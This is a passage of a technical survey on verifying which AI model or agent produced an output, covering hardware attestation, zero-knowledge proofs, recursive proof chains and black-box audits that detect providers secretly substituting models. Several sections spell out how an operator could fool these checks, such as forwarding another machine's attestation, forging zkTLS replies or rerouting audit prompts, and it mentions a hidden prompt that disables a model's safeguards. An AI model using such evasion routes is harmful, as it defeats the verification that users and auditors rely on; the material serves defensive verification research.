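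If the wholesaler moved the invoice agent to AWS, a third party would confirm to the bank that an instruction came from a particular program in the wholesaler's account. A thief with a copied password would have trouble faking that. But the confirmation wouldn't show that the program was version 2. Biometric Update mentions no hash of the weights or the prompt, and the certificates follow SPIFFE, the standard behind SPIRE, which identifies the machine or container rather than the weights.

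AWS's *Understanding agent identities* documents AgentCore's earlier identities. The service creates one automatically whenever a customer deploys an agent. The wholesaler decides what to deploy, so an agent with a tenfold limit would get an identity as easily as the registered one. Customers can also create identities themselves for agents that run elsewhere. AWS could make these identities much more useful to outsiders by adding the agent's root, provided that AWS's own software computed the root from the loaded files.

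### Knowing what a hash stands for

A signed measurement is of little use to the bank without something to compare it with. The registry supplies the agent's root, but the measurement also includes programs the developer didn't write.

| What the machine reports | Where the bank gets the reference value |
|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Their makers, or the cloud provider |
| Runtime code | The developer, or anyone who can build it from source |
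| Weights, adapter, prompt, tools and settings | The registry entry for version 2 |
| GPU firmware | The GPU's maker |

Every update to any of these programs changes a hash. A bank that is slow to add new hashes to its list will turn away honest operators who installed a security update, and one that never deletes old hashes will accept machines with known vulnerabilities. The bank would probably have a specialised firm maintain the list.

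If a program is open source, the bank can build it and compute the hash itself, as Jin and colleagues expect verifiers to do. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same file. If the program is proprietary, the bank learns only that the machine runs the file the developer calls its runtime code. The bank can't tell whether this file hashes the weights before loading them or just copies the expected root into the register.

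*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a research funder that uses a language model to help score proposals. The funder has good reason to keep its files secret, because applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the model. But applicants want to know that the funder used the same rules for everyone. In Bicakci's design, when the funder adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of the expected hashes of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and runtime in a transparency log. A TEE measures what it loads, and an outside verifier compares the result with the list.

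The applicants can then check that the funder hasn't changed the rules since adopting them, but not whether the rules were fair. To judge fairness, they need an auditor who has read the rules. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the funder maintains the list, and would prefer that a regulator or similar independent body do it. He allows the TEE to measure a "verifiable pointer" to the weights instead of the weights. As with the pointers in ERC-8004, this is safe only if the pointer contains a hash of the weights.

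The design also covers the model's input documents. The TEE signs a bundle containing hashes of the proposal as submitted, the cleaned-up text that the model received, and the output. Since the cleaning happens outside the TEE, an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to be sure that nothing went missing. An auditor would have to do the same for a wholesaler that turns PDF invoices into text, and even then the bundle wouldn't establish that an invoice was genuine. Allen and colleagues similarly note that when a trusted program fetches data from the web, the hardware can confirm the source but not that the source is right.

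Bicakci hasn't built the system and gives no figures for its cost, which he says agencies should measure rather than assume to be negligible.

For the invoice agent, the developer could publish the runtime code and keep only the prompt and the adapter secret. The bank or its auditor could then build the runtime, read how it measures the other components, and rely on that check for every later version with the same runtime. The secret components would appear only as salted leaves. The developer would reveal some of its engineering, but in many agents the runtime is probably the least valuable part.

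### Changes after loading

Suppose the wholesaler's server starts correctly at six in the morning. At nine, an engineer logs in through a maintenance account and edits the system prompt in memory. At ten, the bank sends a new nonce and receives a new report, and everything matches. The nonce shows that the hardware has just signed the report, but the measurement inside is still from six o'clock. Bodea and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of later compromise and assume that a component keeps behaving as measured.

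The simplest remedy is to leave out whatever would allow such changes. If the virtual machine has no maintenance account or command line, the engineer can't log in, and the bank can tell from the measurement that the machine is running the version without them. Whenever the agent does need a change, such as loading another adapter, the runtime code can extend the register, and the next report will contain an additional hash that the bank can look up.

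The runtime could also rehash the prompt, the tool definitions and the settings before every payment, which takes well under a millisecond. Rehashing the weights would take a minute or two, so doing that once a night may be more sensible. But repeated hashing catches only changes that leave the runtime intact. An attacker who takes over the runtime through a programming error can make it report the old values. Restarting the machine from the measured files removes such an attacker, at least until they exploit the same error again.

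An agent that can run commands is a particular risk. Jin and colleagues note that the private agent, which nobody has measured, might exploit a weakness in the wrapper to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. They suggest accepting only prompts and other text from the developer, not programs. The invoice agent needs only three tools, so its developer can easily leave out a command line.

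An agent's long-term memory is harder to measure because it is supposed to change. In Omega, the platform software encrypts each entry and numbers it with a counter that can't run backwards, rather than comparing the memory with a reference value. The wholesaler can't edit an entry or restore last week's memory without detection, so all entries come from the measured agent.

### A report from another machine

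The wholesaler could also run the registered agent in a TEE on one machine just to pass the bank's checks, while a second server handles the invoices with the smaller model. When the bank sends its nonce, the second server forwards it to the first machine and returns that machine's report. The report is new, correct and signed by a real chip, but it describes a different computer from the one talking to the bank.

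This is why the report includes the new public key $K$. The TEE on the honest machine generated the key pair, and the private key never leaves that TEE. The second server can forward the report but can't sign payment instructions with the private key. Omega applies the same idea to encryption by putting the hash of a public key in the report. The user and the TEE derive a shared secret using that public key, so a server between them receives only encrypted requests.

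The protection depends on what the runtime code does with the key. The runtime must sign only what the measured agent has produced. If it signed any text the wholesaler sent, the wholesaler could have the second server's instructions signed on the measured machine. The runtime must also generate the key itself, because a key loaded from the wholesaler's disk may have copies elsewhere. The bank can't tell from the report whether the runtime meets these two requirements, so somebody has to read the code, which is another reason to publish it.

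In the system of Jin and colleagues, $H(x, r)$ ties the report to the input and the answer. The developer may leave out the input, but then an agent could present an old answer, with its genuine report, as the reply to a different question. The bank should therefore require both and put its nonce in the input.

### The chip maker and the owner of the machine

All these reports depend on a key that the chip maker has certified. The chip maker, or anyone who stole its root key, could certify a key for a program that imitates a TEE and signs any measurement. Bicakci thinks that states with access to a processor's internal design might also be able to forge reports. He suggests using TEEs from several makers for high-stakes decisions. The bank, for instance, could require matching results from an AMD and an Intel machine, at twice the cost, though both machines might need a GPU from the same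 maker.

A more practical concern is that the wholesaler keeps the server in its own building. Physical attacks have compromised some TEEs, and AMD and Intel have generally treated such attacks as out of scope for their server products. Omega's threat model also excludes them, along with side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use. Cloud customers can accept this risk because the people who can open the server work for the cloud provider and have little to gain from an attack. But the invoice agent's server is in the hands of the wholesaler, the party the bank wants to check.

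The bank could require the wholesaler to run the agent in a cloud provider's data centre. Jin and colleagues assume this setup and trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. The wholesaler would then need an accomplice at the provider to carry out a physical attack. If the wholesaler insists on using its own server, attestation will probably still stop an engineer from swapping in a smaller model to save money, since few companies would take a processor apart for that. The bank has more reason to worry if the wholesaler is in financial trouble and the agent can pay out 50,000 euros a day.

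## Proving which program produced an output

A hardware report on the invoice agent relies on a chip in the wholesaler's own building, but the bank can check a mathematical proof of execution without trusting the machine that ran the agent. The wholesaler runs the program and computes a proof that the program produced the output, and the bank checks the proof with ordinary software. Tampering with the processor or the memory can ruin the proof but can't get a false one accepted.

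A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) generates such proofs for ordinary compiled programs. The proofs are usually succinct, meaning that checking one is much faster than repeating the computation. They can also be zero-knowledge, meaning they don't reveal private inputs. Allen and colleagues note that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" when they mean only succinct. The developer should check whether a zkVM's proofs are actually zero-knowledge, because the secret system prompt would be one of the private inputs.

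### From a program to a proof

For the invoice agent, the process has four steps:

1. The developer compiles the runtime code $P$ and registers $C_P$, a hash of the compiled program.
2. The wholesaler's server runs $P$ on public inputs $x$ (the bank's nonce and a hash of the invoice) and private inputs $w$ (the invoice and the system prompt). The output $y$ is a payment instruction. The zkVM records a trace, which lists the state of the virtual machine after every instruction.
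3. The zkVM computes a proof $\pi$ from the trace.
4. The bank takes $C_P$ from the registry and runs $\mathrm{Verify}(C_P, x, y, \pi)$.

If the proof passes, the wholesaler knows some private inputs $w$ for which $P(x, w) = y$, where $P$ is the program whose hash is $C_P$. A program with one altered instruction has a different hash, so its proofs fail against $C_P$.

A trace can have millions of rows, and a single false row could turn a rejection into a payment. The bank can nevertheless check the trace by looking at a few dozen places, because the prover first turns it into polynomials. Take a column that must increase by 1 in each of $N$ rows. The prover finds a polynomial $f$ of degree below $N$ whose value at the agreed point $g^i$ is the entry in row $i$. The rule for the column then becomes

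$$f(gX) - f(X) - 1 = q(X)\,Z(X),$$

where $Z$ is zero at the point of every row except the last. As with KZG, a suitable polynomial $q$ exists only if the left side is zero at all of these points, which means that every row obeys the rule.

The prover uses a hash tree to commit to the values of $f$ and $q$ at, say, $8N$ other points, and opens a random selection. A further test confirms that the committed values come from polynomials of low degree. If one row is false, the two sides are different polynomials of degree below about $N$, so they agree at no more than about one point in eight. The chance that 40 random points all miss the error is about $8^{-40} = 2^{-120}$. This check catches a single false row because the error spreads to most of the points, whereas a spot check of raw weights easily misses one altered chunk.

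The proof covers the compiled program, including any bugs. In the small network in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, an intermediate sum too large for 32 bits loses its upper bits, and a valid proof then confirms the truncated result. The bank still needs someone to read the source code and reproduce the build to know what $C_P$ stands for, as with attested programs.

Step 2 leaves a larger gap. If the language model runs outside the zkVM, its reply is just another private input to $P$. The wholesaler could type "approve" by hand, and the runtime code would process it correctly and produce a valid proof.

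### Chaining one turn to the next

The agent needs several turns for one payment. It reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order, reads the delivery note and submits the instruction. Separate proofs would show that each turn was correct given its starting state, but not that the starting state came from the previous turn. The wholesaler could skip the turn in which the agent found a discrepancy, or insert a turn from another invoice.

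Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use recursive proofs to prevent this. A recursive proof is one whose program checks an earlier proof as part of its own run. In turn $k$, the program

1. verifies $\pi_{k-1}$ inside the zkVM,
2. checks that the state it is about to use has the hash that turn $k-1$ produced,
3. carries out the turn, and
4. outputs the hash of the new state.

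If step 1 fails, the wholesaler can't produce $\pi_k$ or any later proof, so the bank needs to check only the last one. Step 2 is just as important, because a program that verified the old proof but ignored its result would accept turns in any order.

The program can't contain its own hash, so it receives $C_P$ as a public input and passes the same value on to every turn. The bank checks this value against the registry, because otherwise the first turns could come from a different program.

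Recursion fixes the order of turns within one history but doesn't prevent forks, so the banks still need a common log.

### The Binding Agent ID system

Binding Agent ID (BAID) combines recursive proofs with a blockchain registry. Its identifier consists of the program commitment $C_P$, a hash of the agent's profile, the ID of the responsible user and a readable name. The profile contains behavioural rules, security policies and a template of the owner's face. The same group later produced a salted version of the identifier, which Zhang and colleagues use.

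Before the first turn, the agent proves two things, one of which is that its local profile is the registered one. The program hashes the profile, compares the result with the hash on the blockchain, and uses an inclusion proof to check that the blockchain's state contains that hash. The bank should check that this state is recent, or the wholesaler could rely on a profile the developer has since replaced.

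A matching profile is useful only if the later turns follow it. Lin and colleagues define the state after each turn as the previous state plus the query, the model's answer and the tool's result. They don't say how the profile enters the state, so an implementer would have to make the program carry the profile's hash from turn to turn and read its rules from the profile.

The other proof is meant to show that the owner is operating the agent. A neural network turns a camera image into 128 numbers, and the zkVM checks that they are similar enough to the stored template. The proof doesn't cover the camera or the neural network, and both sets of numbers are private inputs, so an operator who has the template can submit it in place of the new numbers and the two will match. The stored template could also be made up, because the statement being proved, as Lin and colleagues write it, doesn't tie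 the template to the registered profile. The check may keep a stranger from using somebody's laptop, but it doesn't stop an operator who controls the machine.

Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip, using version 1.0 of the RISC Zero zkVM.

| Step | Running the program | Generating the proof | Size of the proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
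| Profile | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The five programs took 73 milliseconds in total to run and 162 seconds to prove, over 2,000 times as long. An invoice that needs four turns would take about three and a half minutes. That delay is acceptable for a payment due in 30 days but too long for one at a checkout.

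In the appendix, Lin and colleagues state that proofs are a constant 150 to 250 KB, but in their measurements each step adds about 250 KB. Each proof seems to include the earlier ones in full instead of compressing them. At that rate, a conversation of 100 turns would need a proof of about 25 MB, which would take about 2.5 seconds to verify. This is more a nuisance than a serious problem, and the group seems to have fixed it. In a 2026 prototype, Zhang and colleagues chained up to 32 proofs, and verification took 67 to 75 milliseconds regardless of how many were chained.

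### Proving what a remote server answered

BAID assumes that the agent calls a language model on another company's server. To prevent the wholesaler from making up the model's reply, it adds a zkTLS proof about the connection to that server. TLS is the protocol used by "https" web addresses. The zkVM checks the server's certificate, recomputes the connection's session key, decrypts the reply, checks its authentication tag and outputs a hash of the text.

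As described, this doesn't stop a dishonest operator. A TLS server signs only the start of a connection, when the two sides agree on the session key. After that, it protects each reply with a tag computed from the session key, which the client also has. The wholesaler can open a genuine connection to the model's server, write "approve", encrypt the word with the session key and compute a correct tag. All the checks in the zkVM will pass. Lin and colleagues' claim that such a forgery would require breaking TLS is true only for somebody who doesn't have the session key.

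A sound version needs a second party that the wholesaler doesn't control. It can hold part of the session key until the reply has arrived, so that the client can't compute tags alone, or it can relay the encrypted traffic and keep a record of it. The bank could be this party. Lin and colleagues don't mention one.

The BAID paper calls its prototype a complete implementation of BAID's authentication, but the evaluation describes no TLS connection, server or model reply. The 40 seconds for a turn therefore doesn't show how long it takes to prove a model call.

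Even a sound TLS proof would establish only which server answered. A certificate contains a domain name but no hash of the model's weights, so the company behind the domain could have replaced the model overnight without changing the certificate. If the company's reply includes a model name, the bank has to trust the company that the name is correct. The proof would be worthless for the invoice agent, because the model runs on the wholesaler's own server, under the wholesaler's own certificate.

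### An agent with weights derived from its key

The alternative is to prove the model's own computation. *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, by Keisuke Suzuki of Hokkaido University, does this on the Solana blockchain's test network for a very small neural network with 16 internal values, 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 416 weights. A standard key-derivation function computes all the weights from the agent's private key $k$, without any training.

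At registration, a zkVM proof shows that the public key and the hash of the weights both come from the same $k$, without revealing $k$. The blockchain stores the public key, the hash of the weights $W_c$ and the hash $c_0$ of the starting state. The agent can then advance one step at a time. For step $t$, a new proof establishes that

$$H(W) = W_c, \quad H(h_{t-1}) = c_{t-1}, \quad h_t = \mathrm{Step}(h_{t-1}, x_t, W), \quad H(h_t) = c_t,$$

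where $W$ stands for the weights, $h_t$ for the internal values and $x_t$ for the input. A program on the blockchain verifies the proof and compares $W_c$ and $c_{t-1}$ with its records. It also requires the agent's signature over the step number and $c_t$. If everything is correct, it replaces $c_{t-1}$ with $c_t$.

The blockchain stores the last state, so the proofs aren't recursive. Each proof is about 1.5 KB, however long the history. The stored state also rules out forks.

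The signature and the weight check stop different attackers. An outsider who has copied the weights passes the weight check but can't sign, while an operator who has switched to another network can still sign any output but fails the weight check. Suzuki makes this distinction, which also applies to the invoice agent.

Suzuki lists 14 numbered threats and some additional cases, and tested these attacks on the blockchain:

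| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Sending an old proof again | Rejected, because the recorded state has moved on |
| Signing with the wrong key, signing the wrong message, or leaving out the signature | Rejected |
| Running other weights under the same identity | Rejected, because their hash differs from $W_c$ |
| Sending two successors to the same state | The first accepted, the second rejected |

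He wrote and ran all the attacks himself, with access to the agents' keys. The tests show that the program performs its intended checks, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles attacks he didn't think of. He accepts theft of the private key as a remaining risk, and the design has no way to recover from it.

In a longer test, one agent took a step about every 20 minutes for 2.36 days. The blockchain accepted all 166 steps, and the agent resumed correctly after two restarts of its host program. In a separate measurement on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, each proof took an average of 39 seconds. At that rate, proving all 166 steps would take about 1.8 hours, even though the agent's network is small.

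Suzuki acknowledges that a network of this size doesn't need such proofs. The agent could publish its weights without revealing anything about the key, and anyone could then recompute each step. He uses proofs because verification takes the same amount of computation for a larger network, and because they let the agent keep its internal state secret.

Key-derived weights let the operator influence the network's behavior to some extent, by generating many keys and keeping the one whose network suits them best. They also don't suit a trained model like the invoice agent's. For a trained model, the developer could register and sign a hash of the weights, and the proof for each step would be checked against that fixed hash in the same way.

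Another gap in the basic design is that the operator can choose any input $x_t$. In an extension, an outside party signs each input, the zkVM checks the signature, and the blockchain compares the signer's key with the one registered for the agent. But the registration proof doesn't cover the signer's key, so a stranger can copy the proof before the owner's registration goes through and register the agent with a different signer. The stranger can't operate the agent without its private key, but the owner can no longer register it.

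Whoever held the upgrade rights to the program that checks everything could have replaced it with one that accepts any weights. Suzuki permanently gave up those rights on 2 August 2026, the day before the paper's date.

### The cost of proving a language model

A general-purpose zkVM is far too slow for a language model. In the prototype of Zhang and colleagues, generating a proof took 45 to 52 seconds when the last step processed 1 KB of data and 180 to 190 seconds when it processed 16 KB, or about nine seconds for each additional kilobyte. At that rate, proving a single pass through the invoice agent's 64 GiB of weights would take about 19 years.

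Specialised proof systems are much faster because they prove a whole matrix multiplication at once instead of following every instruction. The best available comparison is from adapter training, where Liao and colleagues needed about four minutes to prove each training step for a model with 13 billion weights, not counting the commitments. A training step includes running the model on the example, so proving only that run should take less time.

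A language model writes one token at a time, but one proof can cover the whole answer, because a single pass through the model over the finished text gives the probabilities at every position. At temperature zero, the proof must also show that each token was the most probable one at its position. Scaling up from 13 billion weights to the invoice agent's 34 billion gives a proving time of roughly 11 minutes per invoice, plus the time for any commitments the prover can't reuse. This is an extrapolation from training, and a long invoice or secret prompt would increase it. It suggests that such proofs are possible for a few important decisions a day but not for ordinary conversation.

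The developer could combine the two kinds of proof, using a zkVM for the runtime code and a specialised system for the model. Both proofs would contain the same hash of the prompt and the answer, so the wholesaler could no longer type the answer itself.

Arithmetic is another obstacle because these proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas graphics chips use floating-point numbers and round slightly differently between chip types. Suzuki's network uses whole numbers throughout, so the proof and the ordinary run match exactly. A language model would also need a whole-number version, which the developer would have to register and audit. Otherwise, the proof might occasionally give a different token from the one the agent acted on.

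The market for such proofs seems to be small. Suzuki reports that Giza, which started with proofs of model inference, has shifted to agents that manage money on blockchains. Zhang and colleagues consider that proving every step of a language model's reasoning currently takes too much computation for routine use. They suggest proving the loaded code and configuration at start-up, producing evidence about normal operation in batches, and demanding a full proof of an interaction only when it is disputed.

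A proof generated after the bank requests it does not show which model originally approved the payment. If the wholesaler makes 500 payments a month with the smaller model, and the bank demands a proof for a random 1% of them, the bank will select at least one payment in 99% of months. But the wholesaler can wait for the request before running the registered model, version 2, and can supply a valid proof if that model also approves the invoice. The bank catches the substitution only when the two models disagree on a selected payment. If they disagree on 2% of payments, this happens about once in ten months.

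This may still be a good arrangement for the bank, since the payments that might be detected are the ones version 2 would have refused. The wholesaler should have to sign a hash of the complete input and the payment instruction at the time of payment. Otherwise it could look for a different input that makes version 2 approve the payment.

### Static code and live runs

A bare program commitment identifies static code, and anyone can copy it from the registry, so it doesn't show what an agent is running now. A proof of execution is tied to a specific run. Allen and colleagues describe the result of trusted computing as a certificate that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input, although the certificate doesn't include when the run took place.

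BAID's recursive proofs establish the order of the turns, but the protocol doesn't require a nonce from the verifier. So a complete chain of proofs from last week would still pass today, unless the verifier supplied the first query itself and checked that the proof contained it.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* describes a way to prevent the reuse of proofs that a request complies with a policy. Each proof has a nonce and a timestamp among its public inputs. The verifier accepts the proof only if it is valid, the nonce is unused and the timestamp falls within a set window. The nonce has to be part of the proven statement, because an attacker could otherwise attach a new one to an old proof. The verifier also has to keep a reliable list of used nonces, because a proof cannot show whether its nonce has been used before.

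If the bank picks a nonce at ten o'clock and receives a proof that contains it, the wholesaler must have generated the proof after ten, though the model may have run earlier. At temperature zero this makes no difference, since the same program gives the same output for the same input. At higher temperatures, the wholesaler could run the agent with different random seeds until the agent approved the invoice, and then prove that run. The runtime code can prevent this by computing the seed from the nonce and the invoice, provided the bank issues only one nonce per invoice.

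The objection is stronger about what happens after the proof. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization* points out that a proof that a request was authorised doesn't show that the agent then carries out that request. In its prototype, a gateway checks the proof and gives permission before the agent acts. Proving that the agent carried out the request would take evidence from the time of execution, such as remote attestation.

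The bank avoids the problem because it makes the payment itself. The payment instruction is the public output $y$ of the proof, so the bank can execute exactly what it has verified. But the bank does not control the wholesaler's server. If the agent may also delete invoices or change suppliers' account numbers in the database there, a proof can show that the registered program issued the right command, but not that the database carried it out.

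## Checking a model that sits behind an API

So far the wholesaler has run the language model on its own server. Suppose the developer also sells a cheaper edition of the invoice agent for customers without graphics chips. The runtime code, prompt and tools stay on the wholesaler's server, but the model runs at a provider, a company that runs models for others. On every turn, the runtime sends its text to the provider's API, an interface for requests from other companies' programs, and gets text back.

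In this edition, the leaf for the weights can hold little more than the provider's address and a model name. If the model's weights are public, the developer can add a hash of them, but nothing ties that hash to the model the provider runs. Either way, the inclusion proof passes no matter which model the provider runs.

The provider can save money by serving a quantised, smaller or older model under the same name, and the wholesaler may know no more about this than the bank does. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a market in which resellers and aggregators route requests among dozens of upstream deployments. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access without disclosing what lies behind it. In such a chain, even the company that bills the wholesaler may not know which model answered.

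Bugs can also change a model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

### What a customer can tell from the text

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the tests an ordinary customer could run. They considered smaller, fine-tuned and unrelated substitutes, but most of their experiments used a subtler one, a copy of the right model rounded to 8 bits.

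| Test | Size of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the copy's text from the original's | 10,000 training and 1,000 test answers per version | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model who it is | 500 questions per model | The model names its family, but not reliably its size or precision |
| Compare the distributions of answers | 25 prompts, 100 simulated audits | No better than chance when the copy wrote 20% of the answers |
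| Run benchmarks | Four sets of exam-style questions | Mostly similar scores |
| Compare answers word for word at temperature zero | 100 prompts | No provider's answers exactly matched a local run |

The classifier should still catch a crude swap. Its inventors reported about 98% accuracy in distinguishing different models and about 80% in distinguishing larger and smaller models of one series. Identity questions are easier to defeat. When Cai and colleagues added one line to the system prompt telling three non-LLaMA models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly far less often.

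The comparison of distributions uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x,y)$ count the positions at which two answers have the same token. For answers $x, x'$ from the reference model and $y, y'$ from the provider,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If the provider runs the reference model, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. For the smaller models in the experiment, the test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy generated every answer.

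The 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 77.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while the original scored 78.2%. On another benchmark, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original. A provider can also recognise published exam questions and send only those to the genuine model, or blame a low score on an undisclosed temperature setting.

Log probabilities are more informative than text. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, and they are very sensitive to the weights. An auditor with its own copy of the model can compute the same numbers and compare. But Cai and colleagues found small differences between honest runs on different software and chips, so the auditor has to allow for small mismatches. The test also works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and a provider can avoid it by switching that feature off.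 In March 2025, seven of the eleven providers they surveyed returned at least some log probabilities, while four, including Anthropic and AWS, returned none.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more out of plain text by using a local copy of the model as a yardstick:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each.
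2. It runs its own copy 100 times on each prompt, with the same settings.
3. It scores every answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token that the auditor's copy considers most probable.
4. For each prompt $i$, it computes $r_i$, the share of local answers that score lower than the provider's, and breaks ties at random.
5. It tests whether the 100 values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

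If the provider's answer scores higher than 93 of the 100 local ones, $r_i$ is 0.93. One such value means nothing, since an honest provider should produce about ten above 0.9. Forty would be suspicious. Perfectly even values, sorted from smallest to largest, would be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. With $u_k$ as the $k$th smallest of the actual values, the Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared distances from these positions, plus a small constant:

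$$W = \frac{1}{1200} + \sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(u_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{100}\right)^2.$$

The auditor raises an alarm if an honest provider would reach such a value less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that could not distinguish substituted answers from genuine ones would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

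| Substitution | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that switches off the model's safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass over the data, and it beat MMD at telling entirely different models apart. Like earlier tests, it mostly misses 8-bit copies. Its prompts look like normal traffic, so the provider can't easily spot them and use the promised model only for those. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider who knows the method and reroutes the prompts likely to expose a swapped model.

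In trials on real providers, the MMD test flagged a small Llama model 96% of the time at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged a difference between two local machines running the correct model on different graphics chips in only 6% to 9% of trials. An undocumented setting could have the same effect as swapping the model, so these results don't prove that either provider did so. The test also flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face every time because the API dropped a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

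### Honest providers with different settings

Providers add default system prompts, penalise repetition and cut off unlikely tokens, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to distinguish these settings from model substitution. An unusual setting shifts all of an honest provider's answers together, whereas partial substitution leaves a few odd answers among normal ones.

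The auditor again needs a copy of the model. It measures each token's surprisal $s_t$, the negative logarithm of its probability, and compares it with the average $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ that the copy predicts at that position:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The auditor chooses a single temperature for the whole batch that brings the sum of the $z$ values closest to zero, which removes most of the common shift. It then counts the answers that still have $z > 3$. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model locally under 16 to 19 plausible settings and taking the most lenient result.

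On 26 endpoints (a provider's offering of one model) that appeared honest, an audit of 200 requests raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In the short-answer experiments where TokenRhythm compared them, the rank test and MMD never detected a 10% substitution once they had to allow for the same range of honest settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

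*API-TAIL* failed in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings. The audit never caught it at 10%, even with 400 requests, and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. For the bank, the method's definition of the genuine model is also a problem. The plausible settings include different numerical precisions, and some of the endpoints it counts as honest advertise 8-bit weights, so the method accepts an 8-bit copy as genuine. The hash tree would treat that copy as a new agent.

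### Why a hash of the answer doesn't work

The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, so the auditor can't check the provider's model by running the claimed model once and comparing a hash of its answer with a hash of the provider's.

Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. With numbers rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The 16-bit format common in language models, bf16, is about as coarse. One pass through a model involves billions of additions.

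Providers also process several customers' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics chips divide up their sums differently depending on batch size, so one customer's result can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the text after that point may be entirely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. Changing the chip, or the number of chips sharing the model, can have the same effect, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

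These differences follow patterns. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to identify a provider's software and graphics chip from prompts and answers alone.

A provider can remove most of the variation by using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has adopted them, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). With the same model, software and type of chip, an auditor could then require exact equality. Across different providers and chips, the auditor still has to decide how much difference to accept. That tolerance, which a comparison of file hashes doesn't need, can lead the auditor to accuse an honest provider or miss a dishonest one.

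### Fingerprints of the computation

An auditor can learn much more if the provider sends something from inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list layer by layer. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, make a compact fingerprint of the last layer's list, which has 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model:

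1. After every 32 tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations and notes their positions and values.
2. It finds a polynomial, in whole-number arithmetic with remainders, that passes through these 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each.
3. It sends the coefficients along with the answer, plus two bytes for the modulus (the number by which it divides to get the remainders). That makes 258 bytes for 32 tokens, instead of 262 kilobytes for the full lists.
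4. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token.
5. It finds its own 128 largest activations, reads the provider's values for those positions off the polynomial, and compares.

Large activations suit this purpose because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compare the two parts of each floating-point number, the exponent (its rough size) and the mantissa (its digits). They accept a fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close on average.

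| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model on other graphics chips | At most 20 |
| The right model with other software for one part of the calculation | At most 28 |
| The right model with a hidden extra prompt | At least 67 |
| Another model | At least 125 |

The gap between 28 and 67 explains why their tests produced no errors of either kind. An 8-bit copy is much closer to the threshold, and they suggest that the auditor may be able to recognise one reliably only by using the same chips and software as the provider. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect.

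*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a newer scheme that needs 2 bytes per token, compared with TOPLOC's 8, and adds about 1% to the provider's computing time. In the paper's own comparison, the scheme detected 96% of manipulations and TOPLOC detected 83%. TOPLOC's original score was perfect, which suggests that these detection rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks.

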